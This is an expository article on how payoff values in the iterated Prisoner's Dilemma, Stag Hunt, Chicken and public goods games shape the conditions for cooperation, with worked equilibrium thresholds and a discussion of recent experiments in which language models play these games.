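# How payoffs affect cooperation in iterated games, and whether game results predict the behaviour of deployed AI agents

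## The Prisoner's Dilemma, its payoffs and the ways to change them

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Economists, psychologists, biologists and political scientists have used it ever since to study when people, animals or firms cooperate. Computer scientists now have AI systems play it too, partly in the hope that an agent's behaviour in a small, well-understood game gives some indication of how it will behave once deployed. But how much players cooperate can depend heavily on the game's four payoffs, and most experiments with artificial agents use the same four values.

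### A single round

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each decides whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing the other's decision. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 point, the other's at 2, and both together at 3. The table gives Bill's points first, then Rose's.

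| | Rose hands hers over | Rose keeps hers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill hands his over** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps his** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Handing over the cap counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. The four payoffs have conventional names. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation (3 here), and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward (2). If both defect, each gets P, the punishment (1). Any table with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

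If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 points by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Defection gives him more points in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation, and he can work this out without knowing anything about Rose. Rose can reason the same way, so they both keep their caps and get 1 point each, when a swap would have given them 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

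### Repeated rounds

In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base their choice on what the other did before. A player who defects now may therefore lose the other's cooperation later. The strength of that threat depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds when δ = 0.9. Some researchers instead give the stopping probability w, which is 1 − δ. The mathematics is much the same if the game never ends and the players discount later payoffs by a factor of δ per round.

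The repeated game adds a second condition on the payoffs, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. If T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0, turn-taking averages 2.5 points a round and steady cooperation earns 3. If T rises to 7, turn-taking averages 3.5. The players' best joint strategy is then to take turns, with each cooperating half the time, so a cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which players cooperate) of 50% might reflect successful coordination rather than a failure to cooperate.

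It also matters whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose they know that round 100 is the last. Nothing they do in it can affect the future, so both should defect. But then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, doesn't work when every round may be followed by another, because there is no known last round to start from. People rarely follow it even when it does apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

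Most language models seem to be worse than people at backward induction. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that they would play exactly ten rounds. Four of them cooperated in every round of every game. The fifth, GPT-5, defected only in round ten. Defecting in a known last round takes no backward induction, because a player who wants only points does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

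Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash, whose comments Flood printed in a footnote, did not think this refuted his equilibrium idea, because a repeated game differs from a single round. He doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also pointed out that when the game has no fixed end, two players can cooperate in equilibrium if each threatens to stop cooperating for good after one defection. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The payoffs determine how large δ must be for the cooperative equilibrium to exist.

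Nash's threat is now called grim trigger. It is one of five strategies common in this literature, all of which a player can follow by remembering only the previous round. The table shows the move each one prescribes, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After the other alone defected | After this player alone defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
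| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good result (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S), so two players who use it can get back to cooperation after a slip, unlike two grim-trigger players. Against a steady cooperator, all of these strategies except always defect cooperate in every round, so an observer who sees only those rounds cannot tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore asked each model, fifty times per question, what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Each model's answers give a row of the table, with probabilities as the entries.

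### Where 5, 3, 1, 0 comes from

The usual payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They became standard because of a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He invited researchers who had written about the game to submit programs to play it. Fourteen did, and each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Over 200 rounds, two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 points each, and two that always defected would have scored 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs, in which match lengths were random.

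Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Over 200 rounds with a constant defector, it scores 199 to the defector's 204. It won because Axelrod added up points over all matches, and it earned many points with partners willing to cooperate. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argued that the victory owed much to Axelrod's choices of format, scoring rule and payoffs, which he never justified. Their own re-analysis covers only the format and the scoring. On the payoffs, they cite simulated tournaments by Tobias Kretz in which different strategies won under different payoff tables. They also report that, with one exception known to them, later tournaments modelled on Axelrod's reused his payoffs. So did a separate 2004 tournament with 223 programs.

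The habit has spread to research on language models. Pal and colleagues call these values "standard parameters" and use them in their first experiment, then vary them. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, call them the "canonical payoff structure". Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, also use them and justify them by the ordering T > R > P > S, which infinitely many other tables satisfy. Three papers are too few to show how common the values are, but researchers would probably not call them "canonical" unless their colleagues already expected them.

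Using a common payoff table makes results easier to compare, but a language model may recognise the game from its training text. To guard against this, Pal and colleagues removed the game's usual vocabulary from their prompt and labelled the choices L and R. However, their first experiment kept the four most recognisable payoff values in the field.

Cooperation can also change when the payoffs stay fixed. Ye and colleagues kept the payoffs at 5, 3, 1, 0 and changed only the layout of the prompt that told a model it was a strategic player, for instance from prose to a table. One model's cooperation rate changed by 76 percentage points, and another's by one point. If a study tests two payoff tables with differently worded prompts, a difference in cooperation may well come from the wording.

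### Three ways to change the table

Two ratios are enough to describe what matters in a payoff table. The normalised gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, divided by the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The normalised loss, l = (P − S)/(R − P), is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, divided by the same amount. The standard payoffs have g = 1 and l = 0.5. They appear below with four altered versions.

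| Change | T | R | P | S | g | l | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Everything times 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | The same Prisoner's Dilemma |
| T lowered to 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma with less temptation |
| T lowered to 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Stag Hunt |
| P lowered to −1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Chicken |

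**Rescaling** multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, which should change nothing for a player who wants the highest expected total. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, so is the total from each strategy, so the best strategy is still the best and every Nash equilibrium is still an equilibrium. Adding a constant to all four payoffs is also harmless, because the player collects it in each round regardless of what anyone does. One can therefore take any Prisoner's Dilemma, subtract P from each payoff and divide by R − P. The punishment becomes 0, the reward 1, the temptation 1 + g and the sucker's payoff −l, so the resulting tables differ only in g and l.

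All of this assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Suppose a player feels guilty about defecting on a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad as losing 3 points. Under the standard payoffs, the temptation is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to this player, which is less than the reward of 3, so cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice. If every payoff is multiplied by ten and the guilt is still as bad as losing 3 points, the temptation is worth 50 − 3 = 47 against a reward of 30, and the same player defects.

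A player who cares about the partner's payoff need not respond to rescaling. If each point the partner gets counts as 0.8 of a point, the player values mutual cooperation at 5.4 and successful exploitation at 5. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes these values to 54 and 50, so the player still prefers mutual cooperation. Rescaling can change the choice if the table leaves out something of fixed size, such as guilt, the effort of thinking or a rule about fairness. It can also do so if a payoff's worth does not grow in proportion to its amount, as when a second million matters less to a player than the first. A player who responds to rescaling is therefore not simply maximising the points in the table.

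Rescaling the payoffs can also change the game when players are allowed to opt out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player may decline to play and take a fixed payoff between P and R. If that payoff is 2, a player under the standard table who expects the other to defect should opt out, because mutual defection pays only 1. If an experimenter multiplies the other four payoffs by ten but leaves the opt-out payoff at 2, even mutual defection pays 10, and no player has a reason to opt out.

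**Changing the ratios** between payoffs can change the incentive to defect, even when the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lowering T from 5 to 4 halves the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Defection still dominates in a single round, but the smaller gain makes it easier to deter in a repeated game. "Raising the stakes" could mean multiplying the whole table or raising T alone, but only raising T gives a player who cares only about points a new reason to defect. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play under seven different tables. Rapoport and colleagues recount that cooperation was lowest, at 26.8%, under the table with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, for which g and l are both 24.5. The highest rate among the seven tables was 77.4%.

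**Changing the game** requires moving a payoff far enough to break the order T > R > P > S. If R exceeds T, the result is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Defection no longer dominates. With T lowered to 2, each player's best reply is to match the other's move, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player does better on average by cooperating if they correctly expect the other to cooperate with a probability above 50%. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, where hunting hare brings 3 whatever the other hunter does and a shared stag brings 4, the threshold is 75%.

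If instead S exceeds P, with T still the highest payoff and R the next, the game is Chicken. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. With P lowered to −1, the game has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates, and another in which each cooperates with probability 1/3.

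The value of g turns negative when a table becomes a Stag Hunt, and l turns negative when it becomes Chicken. A player who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives up points in that round, but a player who cooperates with a likely cooperator in a Stag Hunt gives up nothing. If an experimenter changes the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt and sees more cooperation, the players may be no more generous than before.

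### Donation games and public goods

Many studies use a simpler form of the dilemma, the donation game. Each player can give up c points to give the other b points, where b is greater than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and both g and l equal c/(b − c), so a single ratio determines the whole game. The exchange of caps is a donation game with a point added to every payoff. A player who gives up a cap loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. In a donation game, defecting gains a player c points whether the other cooperates or defects. The standard payoffs do not fit this pattern, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

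Pal and colleagues used this form in their payoff experiment. They set R at 10, S at 0, T at 10 + x and P at x, and raised x from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. This is a donation game with b = 10 and c = x, shifted upwards by x so that no payoff is negative. The normalised gain is one ninth at x = 1, 1 at x = 5 and 9 at x = 9. The dilemma disappears at both ends of the range, because at x = 0 a player gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, and at x = 10 mutual cooperation gives each player no more than mutual defection.

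The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Each player therefore gets back m/n for every unit they contribute. When m is above 1 but below n, each player does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

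With four players, 20 tokens each and m = 1.6, the return is 0.4 per token. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 44. The return plays the same role as the payoff ratios in the two-player game, and raising it reduces the amount a player loses on each token contributed. If m stays the same while the group grows, the return falls. With two players who each contribute one unit or nothing, and a return of r, the game is again a donation game, with c = 1 − r and b = r.

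### Artificial players

Two kinds of artificial player appear in these experiments. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries out actions and gradually favours those that have brought it more numerical reward, so the payoffs train it. A language-model agent is a program built around a model already trained on large amounts of text. It usually receives the payoffs as words in a prompt, and its written reply counts as its move.

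Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt is typical. In every round it lists the points each player gets for the four combinations of choices, gives the moves from up to ten recent rounds, and asks the model to think step by step about what best serves its long-run interest before naming an action. It also states a 70% chance of another round, but every game lasted thirty rounds. At a true 70%, the average game would end after little more than three rounds, and only about three in 100,000 would reach the thirtieth. In the later rounds, the model therefore saw a continuation probability that was hard to reconcile with the number of rounds already played, and it is unclear whether it was acting on the δ that a researcher would enter into a formula.

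## When payoffs make cooperation possible and when they make it likely

Game theorists usually start from a strategy called grim trigger to work out how large δ must be before a player who wants only points has a reason to cooperate. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good. Suppose Bill knows that Rose uses this strategy. He can cooperate in every round, or he can defect now, getting the temptation payoff once and the mutual defection payoff in every later round. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help him, because he faces the same choice in every round until one of them defects.

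### How long a future cooperation needs

A payoff that is n rounds away only counts if the game lasts that long, which has probability δⁿ. If Bill always cooperates, his expected total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If he defects now, he gets T in this round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

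Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

The last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by R − P. Under the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, Bill expects 6 points from cooperating and 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting, so he is indifferent. At δ = 0.4, he expects 5 points from cooperating and about 5.7 from defecting.

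The condition holds exactly when the average length of the game, 1/(1 − δ), is at least 1 + g rounds. With the standard payoffs, g is 1, so an average of two rounds is enough.

Rose's threat also has to be believable. If Bill defects, grim trigger has both of them defect forever, and neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate, so each would want to carry out the threat. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that from any point in the game, including points the players never expected to reach, neither can do better by switching strategy. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, gives g/(1 + g) as the lowest δ at which both players can cooperate throughout in such an equilibrium. The threshold is the same for all strategies because permanent defection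 is the harshest punishment available.

Changing one payoff can shift this threshold substantially. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and set R at 32, 40 or 48. The threshold is 0.72 when R = 32, 0.4 when R = 40 and 0.08 when R = 48. They tested each value of R at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, defection is the only equilibrium action. In the other five combinations, cooperation is also possible in equilibrium.

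The formula shows only when cooperation is possible, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. In *CoopEval*, a set of tests of language models in social dilemmas, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove for repeated games in general that players can sustain a combination of actions in a subgame perfect equilibrium if it leaves every player better off than a one-round equilibrium does and δ is high enough. They add that defecting throughout is still an equilibrium.

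### A partner who may defect

The threshold g/(1 + g) does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Bill needs to consider S only if he is unsure whether Rose plays grim trigger, because she might defect when he first cooperates.

Suppose Rose either plays grim trigger or always defects, and Bill considers the same two strategies for himself. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and Bill can expect these totals:

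| | Rose plays grim trigger | Rose always defects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill plays grim trigger** | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| **Bill always defects** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If he thinks Rose is equally likely to play either strategy, he should play grim trigger. He risks losing one point to gain four.

The general condition comes from the normalised payoffs, in which R is 1, P is 0, T is 1 + g and S is −l. Let N be the average number of rounds. Grim trigger earns N against itself and −l against a constant defector, while always defecting earns 1 + g and 0. With even odds, grim trigger is at least as good when N − l ≥ 1 + g, so the game must last at least 1 + g + l rounds on average. In terms of δ,

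δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

This condition always requires l more expected rounds than the equilibrium condition. For the standard payoffs, it requires at least 2.5 expected rounds instead of two, which is equivalent to δ ≥ 0.6.

The stricter threshold can also be written in terms of an older measure, Rapoport and Chammah's cooperation index K = (R − P)/(T − S), in which higher values favour cooperation. The difference T − S is the sum of T − R, R − P and P − S. Dividing these by R − P gives g, 1 and l, so K = 1/(1 + g + l), and the stricter threshold is 1 − K. Cooperation therefore becomes the safer bet at 1/K rounds, which can be calculated from the payoffs without δ. For the standard payoffs K is 0.4.

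The criterion originated with Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), who derived it differently in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They started from axioms that a rule for predicting cooperation should satisfy and showed that only one threshold fits them. Breitmoser (2013) summarises the axioms in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*. Rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant should not change the prediction, a higher δ should never make cooperation less likely, and cooperation should vanish as S falls without limit. The prediction should depend on a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S, with equal weight on T − R and P − S.

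The last axiom is the most open to dispute. It gives equal weight to a point gained by exploiting a cooperator and a point lost to a defector, which corresponds to the even odds in Bill's calculation. A player who is more confident that the partner will cooperate should give the possible loss less weight.

Economists usually describe the criterion in terms of risk dominance, an idea from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the best reply to a partner who picks each with probability one half. The repeated game has infinitely many strategies, and Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, explain that Harsanyi and Selten's general definition covers only finite games and has no workable extension to infinite ones. Blonski and Spagnolo therefore compare each cooperative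 equilibrium only with always defecting, because they regard always defecting as the only safe equilibrium.

This uses only part of the original theory. Harsanyi and Selten chose the equilibrium with higher payoffs over the less risky one when the two differed. By that rule, players should cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium, whatever the value of S. Blonski and Spagnolo drop the rule because they want a measure that depends on S, as it intuitively should.

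The comparison includes only grim trigger and always defect, but if grim trigger is too risky, so are the other cooperative strategies. Grim trigger loses only one round's worth of points to a constant defector, and no cooperative strategy can lose less. Tit-for-tat gives the same threshold because it also cooperates with itself and loses only the first round to a constant defector. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2001), an early version of the paper, concluded that for a large range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is an equilibrium but does worse than defection in this comparison.

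### How much trust is enough

Even odds are only a convention, and Bill may have a better idea of what Rose will do. Let p be the probability he gives to her playing grim trigger. He should play it himself when pN − (1 − p)l ≥ p(1 + g), or, dividing by p,

N ≥ 1 + g + l(1 − p)/p.

If a player is certain of the other (p = 1), l drops out and the formula reduces to the equilibrium condition. At p = 1/2, the weight on l is 1 and the formula gives the risk-dominance threshold. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives an equivalent formula in T, R, P and S and proposes values of p between one half and one, such as 0.9, for players who can talk beforehand. Talking makes them more confident of each other but not certain. Under the standard payoffs, a player who is 90% confident needs a δ of only about 0.51 to cooperate.

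The same inequality also gives the confidence a player needs at a given δ:

p ≥ l/(N − 1 − g + l).

Below that value, always defecting is the better reply. The range of beliefs from 0 up to that value is called the *basin of attraction* of always defect. The name fits because, in a population where players gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff, defection takes over if the share playing grim trigger starts inside the basin.

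For the standard payoffs, the required belief is 1/2 at δ = 0.6, 1/5 at δ = 0.75 and 1/17 at δ = 0.9. Tirapongprasert and colleagues stated a 70% chance of another round in their prompt, which requires a belief of about 27% if the model took the figure at face value. A long expected future makes cooperation sensible even with a partner who will probably defect. Compared with mutual defection, a player who cooperates loses one point in the first round if the partner defects, but gains two points in every later round if the partner cooperates.

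Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo also measured how favourable a game is to cooperation by the gap between the actual δ and the risk-dominance threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette object in their survey that there is no particular reason to measure the distance along δ, since using g or l instead could rank the games differently. They prefer the size of the basin of always defect, which expresses how strong the case for cooperation is directly in terms of beliefs. In the experiments they survey, people cooperated more as this basin shrank, mainly in games where cooperation was risk dominant.

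### The threshold depends on the threat

Grim trigger sustains cooperation at the lowest δ because its punishment never ends. Strategies that forgive defection give players a weaker reason to cooperate, so they can require a higher δ.

A player facing tit-for-tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating, accepting retaliation in the rounds when they cooperate. Under the standard payoffs, this earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, compared with 3 in every round from steady cooperation. Discounted to the start of each two-round cycle, alternating earns 5 and steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ, so steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is at least 2/3. In general, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ is at least g/(1 + l) and at least g/(1 + g).

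Tit-for-tat's threat has another weakness. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and Rose defects once by accident. If Bill retaliates, he gets 5, then 0, then 5, and so on. If he lets it pass, he gets 3 in every round. These are the same two sequences as before, so whenever δ is above 2/3 he does better to forgive, and he would not want to carry out the threat that was keeping Rose in line. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) considers two players who take turns learning their best strategy, and covers every deterministic strategy that depends only on the previous round. Tit-for-tat is for this reason not among the three that can form an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift.

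Two win-stay-lose-shift players punish a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. If Bill defects on Rose, the defection and the punishment bring him T + δP, where two rounds of cooperation would have brought R + δR. He has no reason to defect if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = g.

With the standard payoffs, g is 1, and δ has to be below 1 in any game that eventually ends. Win-stay-lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium only in the limit of a game that goes on forever without discounting. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) states the requirement as 2R > T + P, which is the same as g < 1. The standard payoffs make both sides equal to 6, so they don't meet it. If T were 4.9, the strategy would be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.95.

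Delaying the punishment raises the threshold further. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) considers a version of win-stay-lose-shift that reacts to the outcome of two rounds ago instead of the latest one. A defector then loses points one round later, and the condition becomes δ² > g. With g = 0.5, the ordinary version needs a δ above 0.5 and the delayed version needs one above about 0.71.

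Win-stay-lose-shift is also a risky strategy to start with. Against a constant defector, it cooperates every second round and is exploited each time. Repeating Bill's even-odds calculation with this strategy in place of grim trigger gives the condition δ ≥ g + l. For the standard payoffs, g + l is 1.5, so the condition cannot be met because δ cannot exceed 1.

The boundary case g = 1 matters in experiments with language models. Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated except immediately after being exploited. Against that strategy, a constant defector alternates between T and P, which average 3 under the standard payoffs, the same as the reward for cooperating. The strategy was therefore a Nash equilibrium in an endless game, but not in a game with any positive stopping probability. In their series of payoff tables, g reaches 1 at x = 5. With a few exceptions, the models'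 strategies were cooperative equilibria only up to that value. GPT-4o's strategy remained a cooperative equilibrium for most values of x, changing from win-stay-lose-shift to grim trigger as x rose.

### Five tables, five different tests

The formulas let us compare payoff tables from recent experiments with language models. Tewolde and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in their Prisoner's Dilemma. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, or payoffs of 0, −2, −6 and −10. The last two rows come from Pal and colleagues' series, at x = 2 and x = 8.

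| T, R, P, S | g | l | K | δ for a grim-trigger equilibrium | δ for risk dominance (1 − K) | δ for win-stay-lose-shift | Belief needed at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 (limit only) | 14% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 (limit only) | 25% |
| 0, −2, −6, −10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 12, 10, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6% |
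| 18, 10, 8, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.89 | none | 100% |

All five games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the incentive to cooperate differs between them when they are repeated. At δ = 0.75, a player who wants only points has good reason to cooperate at x = 2, unless the partner is very likely to defect, but at x = 8 no equilibrium has both players cooperating throughout. If a model cooperates in every round of both games, its behaviour fits self-interest at x = 2 but needs another explanation at x = 8, such as concern for the partner or a failure to take in the payoffs.

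The 5, 3, 1, 0 and 3, 2, 1, 0 tables have the same equilibrium threshold, but the loss from cooperating with a defector, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, is twice as large in the second. At δ = 0.65, cooperation is therefore risk dominant under the first table but not under the second. Tewolde and colleagues use δ = 0.8 in their main experiments and also ran repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at 0.7 and 0.9. All three values are above both the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds, so these runs cannot show whether models respond when cooperation stops being risk dominant or stops being an equilibrium.

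Games with the same K can also differ. K is 0.4 for both the standard payoffs and Han and colleagues' penalties, so both have a risk-dominance threshold of 0.6. But the temptation to defect is half as large under the penalties. Grim trigger is an equilibrium from δ = 1/3 instead of 1/2, and win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, whereas under the standard payoffs it is never one in a game that ends. But a player loses more by cooperating with a defector under the penalties, so at δ = 0.8 they need to believe the other player is at least 22% likely to cooperate, instead of 14%. This supports Dal Bó and Fréchette's objection to measuring distance along δ, because the two games are equally far above the threshold but require different amounts of trust.

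Pal and colleagues' series is simpler, because g and l are equal in a donation game. The equilibrium threshold is x/10 and the risk-dominance threshold is 2x/(10 + x), so raising x makes cooperation harder by every measure. The series can therefore test whether models respond to incentives at all, but it can't separate a response to temptation from a response to the fear of exploitation. Separating them would require payoff tables that change g and l independently. Lowering S, for example, raises l but not g, so it raises the risk-dominance threshold without changing the equilibrium threshold.

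### Where the thresholds stop helping

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation and permanent defection are only two of many equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches". Under the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, players can sustain any average payoffs that they could jointly produce and that give each of them more than mutual defection would.

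Some of these equilibria are unequal. With the standard payoffs, Bill could cooperate in every round while Rose defects in every second one, so that Bill averages 1.5 points per round and Rose averages 4. Both do better than the 1 point per round they would get if both always defected, so the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep them to this pattern when δ is about 0.85 or more.

Players can also take turns exploiting each other, which under the standard payoffs takes less patience than steady cooperation. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 in this round and 5 in the next, whereas permanent defection would give 1 in each. Players can sustain this alternation if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. When δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, they can therefore sustain a cooperation rate of 50% but not 100%.

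Each threshold applies to a particular equilibrium, which the researcher has to choose. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) names a cooperative benchmark for each game it covers and calculates the lowest discount factor δ that supports it. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, the benchmark is grim trigger. In another game, Promo, the players alternate between two roles, so the calculation requires a separate expected total payoff for each role.

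Every formula so far assumes that another round may always follow. If the players know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect from the start under all five tables. Han and colleagues announce that the game will last ten rounds, so the thresholds in the third row do not apply to players who want only to minimise their penalties and who expect the same of each other.

Payoffs still matter if a player doubts that the partner will reason backwards. Against a partner who plays grim trigger for ten rounds, a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 18 penalty points in total, while one who defects from the first round gets 54. A player who thinks they are reasonably likely to face such a partner therefore has good reason to cooperate early on. How likely that has to be depends on the payoffs, but an equilibrium threshold can't be used to work it out,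 because the calculation is about one player's beliefs.

Grim trigger has the lowest threshold, but it is also the strategy that mistakes damage most. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) analyses players who have a small chance of error on every move. If both players react only to the previous round, they settle into a fixed mix of the four outcomes, however they began. With a 1% chance of error, two win-stay-lose-shift players both cooperate in about 96% of rounds in the long run. Two tit-for-tat players both cooperate in only 25%, because a single error starts a long run of alternating retaliation and, as *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task* notes, tit-for-tat cannot reverse mutual defection once it sets in. For two grim-trigger players, the figure is about 0.5%.

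Such slips occur in experiments with language models. When the program used by Han and colleagues cannot interpret a model's reply after three attempts, it records a defection, which the partner sees in the history. Han and colleagues accept a run only if this happens in at most 2% of decisions.

The standard payoffs allow grim trigger at δ = 0.5, although its cooperation collapses after one mistake, and they rule out win-stay-lose-shift, which recovers from mistakes in two rounds. Other strategies may work under these payoffs and still tolerate mistakes. *It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, proposes a strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but remains an equilibrium when moves sometimes go wrong.

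Breitmoser looked for equilibria that survive both small random changes in how much a player values the payoffs and lapses in which a player forgets the previous round. Players using the strategy he found are likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and unlikely to after mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, both are equally likely to cooperate in the next round. This equilibrium exists only when δ exceeds (g + l)/(1 + g + l), the threshold that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had derived from axioms without reference to any particular strategy. The threshold depends on S because players who randomise sometimes cooperate when the other defects, even if both are following the equilibrium.

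## How people respond to payoffs in repeated games

Rapoport and Chammah's experiments with seven payoff tables were an early sign that people respond to the numbers in the table. In the mid-1960s, they and their colleague Orwant summarised existing research as showing that people cooperate more when R is higher and less when T or P is higher. The table that produced the least cooperation in their own experiments has a K of only 0.02. Early experimenters also noticed that most pairs settled into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection and rarely left it. An average cooperation rate of 50% may therefore come from a mixture of pairs who nearly always cooperate and pairs who hardly ever do.

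The thresholds are hard to test with data from that period. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that psychologists often had people play a single game lasting hundreds of rounds. Someone who plays only one game cannot learn from earlier games with other partners. Economists later had people play dozens of short games and found that payoffs affect experienced players much more than beginners.

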